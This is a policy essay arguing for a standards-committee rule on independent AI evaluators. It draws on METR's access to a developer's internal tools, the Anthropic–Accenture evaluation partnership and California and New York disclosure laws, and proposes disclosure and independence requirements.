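For now, voluntary outside assessments weaken the case for joining standards committees. A frontier developer gave outsiders access to its internal systems without any standard requiring it, and METR published findings within weeks. Researchers who could do this work give up more by spending their time on committees, though there are few places for them to do it.

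The agreements also leave open some questions that standards committees are used to answering. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least 1 billion dollars in this field over five years. Rules on independence seem overdue when that much money is coming from one of the companies under evaluation.

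A standard for evaluators could do for them what ISO/IEC 42006 does for certifiers. It wouldn't need to say how dangerous a model may be, so it would avoid the argument over limits that makes EN 18228 so permissive. The first draft might require an evaluator to:

- state what the developer withheld or redacted, and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR already does
- disclose financial and personal ties to the developer
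- record which models, tools and staff the evaluators could reach, and for how long
- tell the public if the developer ends the access early

SB 53 already requires a developer to describe and justify any redactions in the documents it publishes under the law, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. A committee could extend that rule to evaluators' reports. The committee could also address whether tests are repeatable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If METR and another evaluator test the same model in different ways and disagree, readers need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

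Committees could also do harm here. Developers that already have agreements with evaluators would offer them as the first draft, and a working group might adopt the least demanding one as the common minimum. A company could then give evaluators two weeks with a finished model and truthfully claim to meet the international standard. Evaluators who have spent months inside a developer would be the right people to object, because they know which kinds of access mattered. But METR is already short of staff, according to the Gyges post, and working groups would not schedule their meetings around its evaluations.

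A standard could not on its own oblige a company to let evaluators in; a legislature would have to do that. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. Neither law requires a developer to grant access or defines what makes an evaluator independent, though a standard could supply that definition.
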